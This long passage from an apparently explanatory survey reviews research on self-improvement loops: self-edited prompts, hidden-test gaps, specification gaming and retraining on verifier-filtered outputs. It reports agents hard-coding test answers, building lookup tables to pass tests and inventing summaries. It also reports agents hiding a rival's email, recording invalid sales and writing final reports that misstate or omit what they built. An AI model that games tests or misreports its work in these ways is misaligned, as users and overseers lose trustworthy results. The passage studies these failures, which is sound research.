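A loop can also revise the instructions that shape all of a model's later answers. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models edit their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The system prompt is part of the harness, but the code around it stayed fixed.

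Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, hold test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and then accept or reject the draft. It could also declare that it had converged, which ended the run. Stroganov assigned no goal in some runs, told the model to make itself happier in some, and told it to make itself better in others. He ran each combination three times, for 54 runs in all, and normally stopped a run after 20 accepted versions.

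| Model | Runs that declared convergence | Accepted versions by then |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 1–10 (median 2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 1–7 (median 2) |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 6–20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3–11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 4 and 15 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 2 |

Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model still did not declare convergence. He concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the goal. That fits the Claude models, which always stopped, but the goal mattered a good deal for the other four models. Together, those four declared convergence in 9 of 12 runs with no assigned goal, 3 of 12 when asked to become happier, and 1 of 12 when asked to become better.

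A declaration of convergence stops the revisions but doesn't show that another round would have left the prompt unchanged. The runs that continued behaved quite differently from one another. In the long GPT-4o run, the prompts mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Grok-4, when asked to improve, soon reached a nearly constant text and kept adding a word or two, such as "health literacy", until it hit a technical limit. One Gemini run on happiness rotated through characters such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism. Each criticised the one before, and the main characters returned every four or five versions.

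Stroganov then checked whether the accepted changes made any difference. For a sample of changes made under the instruction to improve, he generated answers to the model's own test questions with the old and new prompts. The same model, using the old prompt, judged the unlabeled answers. He showed it each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it stayed the same.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
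|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not detect any effect from its own rewriting. GPT-5.1 seems to have made itself worse, as its prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400 and its answers became wordier and less concrete. Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first version, which replaced an empty prompt. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two made no detectable difference, so the models lost little by stopping early.

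Because each model judged its own answers, these figures can't show whether users would notice an improvement. The models also accepted changes on very little evidence. In 631 notes and explanations, they never considered that the result of a single test conversation might be due to chance.

Repeated runs of the same model ended with similar but not identical prompts. Stroganov recorded which groups of value words, such as those for honesty or safety, appeared in each final prompt. He measured the overlap between two prompts as the number of groups in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.59 for prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models, a modest gap but one very unlikely to be due to chance. Length also varied between runs of the same model. Claude Sonnet's three attempts to become happier, for example, ended with prompts of between 8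 and 203 words.

Part of the similarity was there before the loop began. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-editing, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers. The final prompts may mostly reflect tendencies the model already had.

### A classifier that tuned itself worse

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that got worse even though it had correct answers to check its work against. The system, Pythia, uses a language model to decide whether a doctor's note records a certain symptom. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes for shortness of breath, chest pain and brain fog, which is cognitive trouble that can follow Covid. The loop could use 200 notes to improve its prompt, and the researchers kept the other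 200 for validation.

Pythia's first prompt was only the symptom's name. In each of seven rounds, it classified the first 200 notes, wrote explanations of its errors and revised the prompt. If it had missed too many real cases, it revised the prompt to raise sensitivity, the share of real cases it found. If it had produced too many false alarms, it revised the prompt to raise specificity, the share of notes without the symptom that it classified correctly.

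The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. It ranges from 0, when the classifier finds no real cases, to 1. The scores below are from the validation notes.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1 in round 1 | F1 in round 7 | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | Round 2 (0.44) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | Round 1 (0.72) |
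| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | Round 6 (0.76) |

For brain fog, sensitivity swung between 1 and 0. A revision meant to reduce false alarms made the prompt so strict that the classifier missed every real case, and the next revision, meant to recover those cases, overcorrected. In rounds three and six, the classifier found no cases, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97% because only about six of the 200 validation notes recorded brain fog. A program that always answered "no" would be right 97% of the time.

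Cagan and colleagues say the instability was worse for rarer symptoms. The swings in sensitivity fit that description, but the overall decline does not, since F1 fell more for shortness of breath than for chest pain, which was about half as common. The small number of cases also exaggerates the swings, because with six cases a different answer on one note moves sensitivity by 17 points.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that watched the results and told the system to change direction whenever a round brought no improvement. With this agent, the system achieved an F1 of 0.47 for brain fog on the notes it could use and zero on the validation notes. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the team's plain-language account, attributes the failure to stronger oscillations. The paper instead reports that the guiding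 agent reduced oscillation on the notes the system could use but overfitted to them, and the gap between the two scores supports that explanation. The guiding agent did much less harm with the more common symptoms, and validation F1 reached 0.75 for shortness of breath.

The remedy that worked was a selector agent. After all seven rounds had finished, it picked the one with the highest F1 on the visible notes. This prevented the collapse, but the agent picked round one for all three symptoms, which discarded everything the loop had done after that round. It also missed a better brain fog prompt from round two, because the few visible cases were a poor guide to the validation notes.

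Cagan and colleagues report that the selected prompt's F1 score on brain fog was 331% higher than that of an expert-written word list. But the list had flagged every note, which gave it an F1 of 0.058, and the prompt's 0.25 was still low. On shortness of breath, the word list did slightly better than the prompt, at 0.79 against 0.75.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a case where the best-scoring round was apparently not the best choice. A prompt-writing agent used its whole history of attempts to choose a final prompt that it had never validated. That prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the highest validation score. The difference is four examples, which could easily be luck.

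## Experiments that compare visible tests with hidden ones

The clinical researchers could tell that their guiding agent had overfitted only because they had withheld 200 notes from it. Experiments on coding agents now include the same check. After an agent has improved its program against visible tests, researchers run hidden tests of the same specification and measure the gap between the two pass rates.

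### SpecBench

The SQL database and the lookup-table compiler that Zhao and colleagues described come from SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks. The smallest task is a parser for JSON, a common data format, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines. The largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. The reference programs pass both suites, so it is possible to get full marks on both, with no gap between the two scores.

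Three coding agents attempted the tasks: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that the researchers ran with several other models. An outer program chose which candidate the agent should work on next, using one of three search strategies:

- Linear: the agent revises a single candidate again and again, and the last version is the result.
- Autoresearch: the agent also works along a single line, but the program keeps the candidate with the best visible score.
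- AIDE: the search branches, usually from the candidate with the best visible score, and can also start new drafts.

Every model scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

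Length is a poor predictor for any single run, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Length itself may not be the cause of the trend, because the visible test suites did not grow with the programs. They averaged 53 tests for the shortest group of tasks and 54 for the longest, so the short programs had about one visible test per 100 lines of code and the long ones had fewer than one per 800 lines. Longer programs with proportionally more tests might have shown a smaller increase.

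The typical gap stayed above zero at every step of the search, and with Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The team had seen something similar in an earlier study of agents that speed up code for graphics processors. There the visible score was the speed of one routine, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a hidden gain by 26 percentage points after ten steps and by 58 after 100. Some of this difference may not come from faults in the code. If a routine takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5% overall, which is easily hidden by variation in timing.

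Keeping the best-scoring candidate helped in some runs and hurt in others. In the clearest case of harm, AIDE chose the lookup-table compiler over a genuine 7,900-line compiler from the same search. Across all the tasks, though, Codex had its best hidden score under AIDE and its largest gap under Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap under AIDE, and Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. AIDE and Autoresearch both favour high visible scores, but the order of their gaps reversed between Codex and OpenCode, so that preference alone can't explain the results. The typical gap stayed flatter over time under Autoresearch. This may be because no candidate can beat one with full visible marks, so the loop keeps it whether or not it is good, while Linear continues rewriting.

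### What a gap means

A large gap on SpecBench may reflect weak engineering instead of gaming, as it did with the SQL database. Weaker models, as ranked by a general-knowledge test called MMLU, had larger gaps than stronger ones despite nearly equal visible scores, which supports this explanation. But the trend could also arise because weaker models take more shortcuts when they can't do the real work. Weak engineering doesn't explain the lookup table, since the same search had already produced a working compiler.

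Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so 9 points is a single test. The agent could evidently combine the features once the visible tests required it. On the C compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points. The researchers suggest that the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code.

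A gap can also come from a requirement that the visible tests don't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a public suite of more than 900 C programs as its tests. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice, which it compiled without reporting an error. The public suite contains only valid programs. The suite also supplied 150 of the 299 hidden tests, so about half of them had been available while the compiler was being written. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two thirds of the rest.

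The size of a gap is a poor measure of how good a program is. On the compiler task, programs that didn't work at all had gaps of zero, because they failed both suites. If a program's visible score rises from 30% to 100% and its hidden score from 25% to 60%, the program has become much better, but its gap has grown from 5 points to 40. For this reason, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting the two scores separately and treats a rising visible score with a falling true score as the sign of over-optimisation.

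The lookup table meets that stricter standard, and so do two cases in *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to improve other agents. Two DeepSeek models wrote instructions for the kinds of task they could see and used keywords to decide which instructions applied. The visible scores rose by 8 and 59 points, and the hidden scores fell by 15 points both times.

Human reviewers can check how often a gap between visible and hidden test results involves gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three agents 154 difficult programming problems in a workspace where they could read and edit the test files, and hid up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Reviewers judged that four of the nine were honest attempts, two contained hard-coded answers, and three used rules of thumb that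 work only on some inputs. Each honest attempt failed just one hidden test. Three more rule-of-thumb solutions passed every hidden test. The hidden tests therefore flagged some honest work and missed some shortcuts.

The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, and Claude Code on three. Codex also did so on one of the 145 sound problems. Such tests are common outside the laboratory too. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark, are broken.

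A gap between visible and hidden scores is better evidence of gaming when an honest solution should do equally well on both suites. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built prediction tasks like this in *BAITBENCH*. In one task, each sample comes from a source, such as a device. Part of the number to be predicted follows from the sample's measurements, and part is a fixed offset for that device. The same devices appear in the training data and the visible test, so an agent can look up a device's past values and score almost perfectly. The hidden test uses new devices, so past values are no help, but an honest model predicts as well as before.

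Two AI judges classified 57% of the runs by seven agents as gaming. On the prediction tasks, the median rise in error from the visible to the hidden test was 1.005 in the gamed runs and 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so some agreement between their labels and these gaps was inevitable. But in 88% to 100% of the runs that both judges called gaming, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method, so they had not simply failed to notice a flaw in their design.

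### Building to the test

The library experiment by Ma and colleagues varied whether agents could use the tests. The agents had to rebuild a data table written for the web framework React as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. They could study and run the original, so they did not have to guess what the table should do. GitHub's Copilot agent attempted the task with two models, three times in each of three conditions.

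In one condition, the agents had no access to the 222 tests. In another, they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but could not read the test code. Their instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The last condition was similar but left out that warning and some other guidance. The researchers then checked whether the demonstration page used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

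| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | Runs that used the library throughout | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Runs that used the library throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165–189 | 3 of 3 | 148–173 | 3 of 3 |
| Tests with the warning | 222 | 3 of 3 | 161–222 | 1 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | 222 | 1 of 3 | 221–222 | 0 of 3 |

Agents implemented many more of the required behaviours when they had access to the tests. Without them, every agent delivered a real library, but it lacked between 33 and 74 of those behaviours. With them, all but one of the 12 runs scored full marks or one less. The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that never used the tests. It delivered a real library and scored 161, much like the runs without tests. However, seven of the 12 runs with tests put at least some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page.

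The runs with tests also skipped other work that the tests didn't measure. Without tests, each Claude run wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own and the file needed to publish the library. None of the six Claude runs with tests wrote either, even when the library itself was sound. The final reports did not mention such omissions. One GPT-5.5 run said it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing as requested, but it had put everything in a single 1,758-line file and built no library.

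With only three runs per model in each condition, these results show that the behaviour occurs but give little idea of how often. The effect of the warning is uncertain for the same reason, and because the researchers changed other guidance along with it. Claude used its library throughout in all three runs with the warning and in one of three without it. GPT-5.5 ignored the warning in both runs where it used the tests.

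### Eight ways to game a specification

Programming tests are a narrow setting. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* covers eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. It tests models already in use, so it measures their tendency to game a task without any training on that task.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sending the link for customer ratings less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
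| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one with a wrong expected answer |
| Hard coding problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, facts | Choosing a wrong answer after being told that it will score highly |
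| Multiple choice, actions | Choosing a harmful action that earns a high reward |

All the leading models tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, had the lowest. These averages combine different kinds of behavior. A model that invents a summary has clearly deceived the user, but one that changes its code to pass an incorrect test may have concluded that it misread the problem. A model that picks the answer the grader is said to prefer may think the user wants that answer.

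To see whether reinforcement learning increases gaming, the researchers compared four models before and after such training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier value. The average increase was 301%, to about four times the earlier rate, in the coding settings, which here include data entry, and 43% in the other settings. All the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems, so they may have learned gaming there.

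Greater ability explains some of the increase, because several of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to game it. In three of the pairs, the training also turned a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, so either the training itself or the longer reasoning could be responsible. Both models in the fourth pair, from the OLMo family, reason at length, and that pair had the smallest increase. But the earlier OLMo model learned by imitating the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning, so it may already have picked up the tendency to game tasks from them.

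Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming, and the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at the high setting.

### How far instructions reduce gaming

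The same study tried two kinds of instruction. One gave the model an honest way out of an impossible task, such as skipping the article with the empty file. This brought gaming in data entry below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. It worked less well on the coding problems. Averaged over the three impossible tasks, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but left gaming by the others unchanged or slightly higher.

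The other instruction forbade the specific exploit, for example by telling the sales agent never to record a sale the customer had not confirmed. Gaming fell almost to zero in sales but only modestly on the coding problems. Few users could write such an instruction, because they would have to know the exploit beforehand.

Prasad and colleagues tested a more general rule on newer models, warning them against several kinds of shortcut, including the ones in their tasks. The gaming rate fell only from 60% to 54%. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed slightly more. The rule does make the results easier to interpret, because without it an agent that took a shortcut to maximise the visible score could be said to have done as it was asked. Agents still took shortcuts in more than half the runs when the rule forbade them.

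Asking agents to examine their own work has not reliably reduced gaming either. When Prasad and colleagues had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, 56% of runs involved gaming, the same as without the request. In their earlier study of graphics code, Zhao and colleagues interrupted the loop at random and asked the model whether it was exploiting the benchmark. With a 15% chance of interruption per step, the share of runs that improved on the visible tests but not the hidden ones fell from 79% to 62%. With a 10% or 20% chance, the share did not fall, which suggests that the improvement at 15% was partly luck. Interrupting after every visible improvement lowered the share to 59%, but on a second set of tasks it raised the share from 44% to 65%.

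### Hidden tests, broken prompts and changing specifications

Other remedies change the tests instead of the instructions. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) combined three of these remedies in a loop that writes prompts for agents, such as one that answers an online shop's customers. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned a specification into tests, and another revised the prompt until it passed the visible tests. The hidden tests used reworded requests and borderline cases.

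After the loop finished, a third copy wrote deliberately broken prompts. One of these let the agent act on an account without checking the customer's identity. If a broken prompt passes every visible test, the tests don't catch that fault. Finally, Rehan changed the specification and ran the loop again from the old prompt. The experiment used four specifications, with three runs for each version.

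| | Original specification | Changed specification |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every visible test | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Hidden tests passed in those runs | 97% | 78% |
| Broken prompts caught | 96% | 100% |
| Old behaviours still intact | – | 97% |

These figures don't show that the remedies prevent gaming. The hidden tests and broken prompts measured the result without affecting the loop, and Rehan did not run a version without them for comparison. The 97% was also easier to reach than it would be on SpecBench's hidden tests, because many of Rehan's hidden tests were variations on visible ones instead of new combinations. Rehan suggests that in practice developers should make failed hidden tests visible and run the loop again. That would repair the faults those tests reveal, but they could no longer serve as an independent check.

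The broken prompts exposed particular gaps in the tests. In one run, the tests did not catch a data agent that made up its figures, and in two others they did not catch an agent that skipped its instructions for handling incidents. However, each specification had only five to seven kinds of broken prompt. The copy that wrote the tests was given the specification file, which listed them, so it may have aimed its tests at those faults.

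Changing the specification had the largest effect. The new prompts kept nearly all the old behaviour but failed 22% of the hidden tests for the new version, despite passing every visible test. Five runs never passed all the visible tests. In some failed runs, the loop oscillated because changing the prompt to pass one test made it fail another. Rehan attributes this to tests that contradicted each other where the specification was unclear. If so, no prompt could have passed them all, and more rounds would not have helped.

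### How well agents write tests

A loop that builds new software often has no tests except those an agent writes. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how good such tests are. They took 165 existing applications, wrote a detailed specification of each, and made an average of 74 broken versions per application, each violating a single requirement. Agents had to write a full test suite from the specification alone. In a separate task, the agents wrote the application itself.

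| Model | Broken versions caught | Tests that the correct program passes | Reference tests passed by the model's own application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

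The best agent missed almost half the broken versions, although its own application passed 92% of the reference tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program, it wrote fewer wrong tests, but the share of broken versions it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so misunderstanding the specification is not the main reason for the misses. Sol's test suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites and often left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files, but Sol tested it with only one, so the broken version that ignored every file after the first passed.

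Sol caught 31% of the broken versions at its lowest reasoning setting and 47% at its highest. Combining tests from different models helped less than raising the reasoning setting. Three models together caught 59%, compared with 54% for the best of them alone.

These percentages don't estimate how many real bugs the tests would catch, because the researchers deliberately made faults that were hard to notice. Of the broken versions, 73% failed only one test in the reference suite, which typically had almost 700. A real bug may affect more of a program's behaviour. On small problems, agents can also do much better than existing methods. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent wrote tests for 41 recent programming-contest problems and outperformed all five alternatives, including the test generators behind two well-known datasets.

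Incorrect tests may cause as much trouble as missing ones. At Claude Opus 5's rate, a suite of 500 tests would contain about 20 that a correct program fails. Egashira and colleagues removed such tests by running every test on the correct program, but developers of new software have no correct program to run. A loop that requires candidates to pass every test would reject a correct program and keep changing it. *EvilGenie* found the most hard-coding where tests rejected correct answers.

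In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages and wrote their own tests. They usually stopped when those tests passed, but only 53% of the stages that ended this way also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. This share was 25% when the previous stage had failed. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, agents overlooked the earlier error and built the next feature on top of it. Some hidden-test failures had less to do with the program's behaviour. In 18% of failed stages, the cause was that the hidden tests would not compile with the agent's code, often because a function's name or type didn't match the one used in the tests.

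## Experiments in which the model is retrained on what passed

An error that the verifier misses can do lasting damage if the loop then trains a model on it. Experiments with such loops have ended in steady gains, plateaus and complete collapse. The outcome seems to depend more on what kinds of errors pass than on how many.

### Sample, filter, train, repeat

The basic method dates from STaR in 2022. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a model repeatedly trains on whichever of its own solutions reached correct answers. The later method ReST-EM follows the same steps with repeated sampling.

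In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) ran five rounds of this loop with several filters. In each round, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The table shows the model's accuracy on separate test problems.

| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
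|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 7,473 | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Correct answer | 46,836 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Most common of the eight answers | 47,561 | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| Correct answer and sound steps | 30,983 | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

With the usual filter, which checks only the answer, nearly all the gain came in the first two rounds. Zhang attributes this to solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, such as one that calculates 9 × 5 as 50 but still gives 45 as its final answer. The strictest filter recalculates each sum it can find, checks for quantities that change without reason, and rejects impossible results such as a negative number of people. It removed about a third of the solutions with correct answers.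 With this filter, accuracy on harder problems that the model never trained on rose from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with 46.2% when the filter checked only answers.

The five-point lead on GSM8K is too large to come from the one- or two-point variation that Zhang saw between repeated evaluations. Whether lucky guesses explain the lead is less certain, because the checks are crude. A solution passes even if one in five of its sums is wrong, or if the program finds no sums at all. The program also tracks quantities by matching their names. The checks probably rejected some sound solutions.

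Other loops levelled off even sooner. *EvoCoT* (2025) describes training on reasoning that models write when given both the question and the answer. One small model's average score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds and gained nothing in the third, while Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly in the first round and then declined. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained search agents on questions they generated themselves. Rounds after the second brought little or no improvement.

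A plateau can also come from a lack of new problems. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a geospatial reasoning model trained on a fixed set of questions had nearly stopped improving by round six. When the researchers instead doubled the accumulated training questions for each new version, accuracy kept rising.

### A trial with leaky tests

Filtering with a test suite produces more errors than filtering with an answer key. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a July 2026 trial that measured how these errors affect training. The main comparison was preregistered, meaning that the hypothesis and analysis were fixed before the data were collected.

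Both arms of the trial trained the same coding model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One arm rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's own tests, about three per task. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each arm ran for 400 steps with five random seeds, and the final models then attempted 292 other tasks.

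The arm with the stronger tests ended only 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 95% upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin set in advance.

This happened even though the original tests were flawed. They rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger suite, and an audit of all of them found that 48% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as time limits or faulty tests in the larger suite. The errors clustered in a few tasks, so the uncertainty around the 48% is wide, from 36% to 60%. For two other small models, the figures were 45% and 63%.

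Training did not make these false positives more common. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within chance variation. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. Sixteen samples per task, drawn before training, were enough to flag the tasks prone to false positives. On the flagged tasks, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

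The reward rule partly explains why the share stayed level. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. Training does favour wrong programs when they are the only ones in a group to pass, but this happened in only about 12% of groups with any passing program.

The result is reassuring only for short training of small models. Training raised held-out scores by about two points in both arms, so a loss of 0.75 points would have been more than a third of the benefit. A larger model might also find exploits that these models could not. Runs of 800 steps on two of the models also showed no growth in false positives, but they reused the same 250 tasks. For one of the two models, the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

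### A decline that the dashboard missed

The cascade experiments in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) ended much worse. A cascade saves money by having a cheap model, the student, answer every question. A verifier checks the answers, and a more expensive model, the teacher, replaces the ones the verifier rejects. Rajput and colleagues added a loop that trained the student on the teacher's replacements, hoping the verifier would reject fewer answers each round.

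The experiment used GSM8K, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. A dashboard based on the verifier's judgments showed an error rate of about 3% in the delivered answers throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Even without training, the true rate was about 13%, so the dashboard was wrong before the loop began. Such a dashboard can hardly be more accurate, because the system has already replaced the answers the verifier rejected and counts the rest as correct.

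Rajput and colleagues tested students of two sizes with three teachers, one of them from the student's own model family, and error rose in every case. With continued training, the students eventually stopped giving answers in the required format. They attribute this to training on only the hardest questions, in another model's style. The verifier's false positives hid the decline but did not directly cause it, since answers the verifier accepted never entered the training data.

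A stronger verifier would have missed fewer errors but cost more. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the student's wrong answers, while two stronger verifiers accepted 5% to 9%. But one of these, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so the teacher had to answer nearly half the questions. Better students were also harder to check. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest student and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion parameters.

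### The proposed error floor

Rajput and colleagues argue that even a successful loop of this kind would stop short of zero error. Let q₀ be the share of the student's answers that are wrong at the start, and β₀ the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The proposed floor is

q₀ · β₀.

Suppose 40 of every 100 answers are wrong (q₀ = 0.4) and the verifier accepts ten of those 40 (β₀ = 0.25). The teacher replaces the other 30, and the student trains on the replacements until it gets all 30 right. The student now gets 90 answers right instead of 60, so the loop needs 30 fewer calls to the teacher. But if the teacher is always right, users still receive ten wrong answers per hundred, the same as before training. As in the earlier example of persistent errors, the remaining errors are the ones the verifier misses.

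The real runs could not confirm this, because the floor is the error that remains after the student improves, and no student improved. Rajput and colleagues therefore simulated a simple classifier that could learn from its corrections. Delivered error fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off. The formula had predicted 33%, so some of what the classifier learned from visible errors also fixed hidden ones, and q₀ · β₀ was closer to an upper limit than a floor. The researchers acknowledge that some error was almost certain to remain, because they designed the simulation to exclude hidden errors from training. The simulation also cannot show how large the floor would be for a language model.

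### Why the results differ

In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, false positives led to plateaus or collapse, which seems to contradict the leaky-test trial. Model size cannot be the whole explanation, since one of their models had only 1.7 billion parameters and training lasted 500 steps. The J threshold does not explain the difference either, because both verifiers initially accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones.

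The false positives also differed. Writing "python" earned a reward on every sum, so a model could learn the habit once and reuse it, whereas a wrong program in the leaky-test trial passed only because of gaps in the tests for its own task. Even in the task with the most wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the model had no single trick to learn. The arithmetic models also had more room to change, since a perfect verifier raised their accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

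False negatives did less lasting damage than false positives, because they push a model to change its style rather than reward it for continuing as before. This held even when Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer written in English. At first, almost no answer received a reward. The Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models still improved at arithmetic.

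Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a more general explanation. Training updates the weights on a whole batch of questions at once. In the models they measured, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest came from other questions. One wrong reward therefore has little effect, but many matter if they all push the weights in the same direction.

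Suppose a share ε of the B questions in a batch have wrong rewards. Let ρ_e measure how far the pushes from these errors agree with one another, from 0 for unrelated pushes to 1 for identical ones, and let ρ_g measure the same for correct rewards. If all the pushes are equally strong, the errors' total sideways push, as a fraction R of the correct push, is

R² = ε · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

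The table shows R when 30% of rewards are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors with a shared direction (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors cancel out as the batch grows, but errors with a shared direction do not. In an experiment on mathematics problems, Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the rewards at random, and the expected direction of the update stayed the same. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right destroyed that direction.

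This would explain why scattered faulty programs did no measurable harm while a single magic word ruined a model. It is still an inference, because no one has measured the updates from a test suite that lets faulty programs through in the same way. The cascade needs a different explanation, because its training data contained no answers that the verifier had wrongly accepted.

### Rewarding the majority answer

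Some loops have no answer key. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and 32 answers per question. On two of three training sets, the best results matched those of training with the correct answers.

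On the third set, about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy rose at the same rate as with real answers until it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps. Then it collapsed, while the model trained on real answers kept improving. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and gave the same final answer to almost every question. Repeating one answer earns the highest possible reward because all 32 answers agree.

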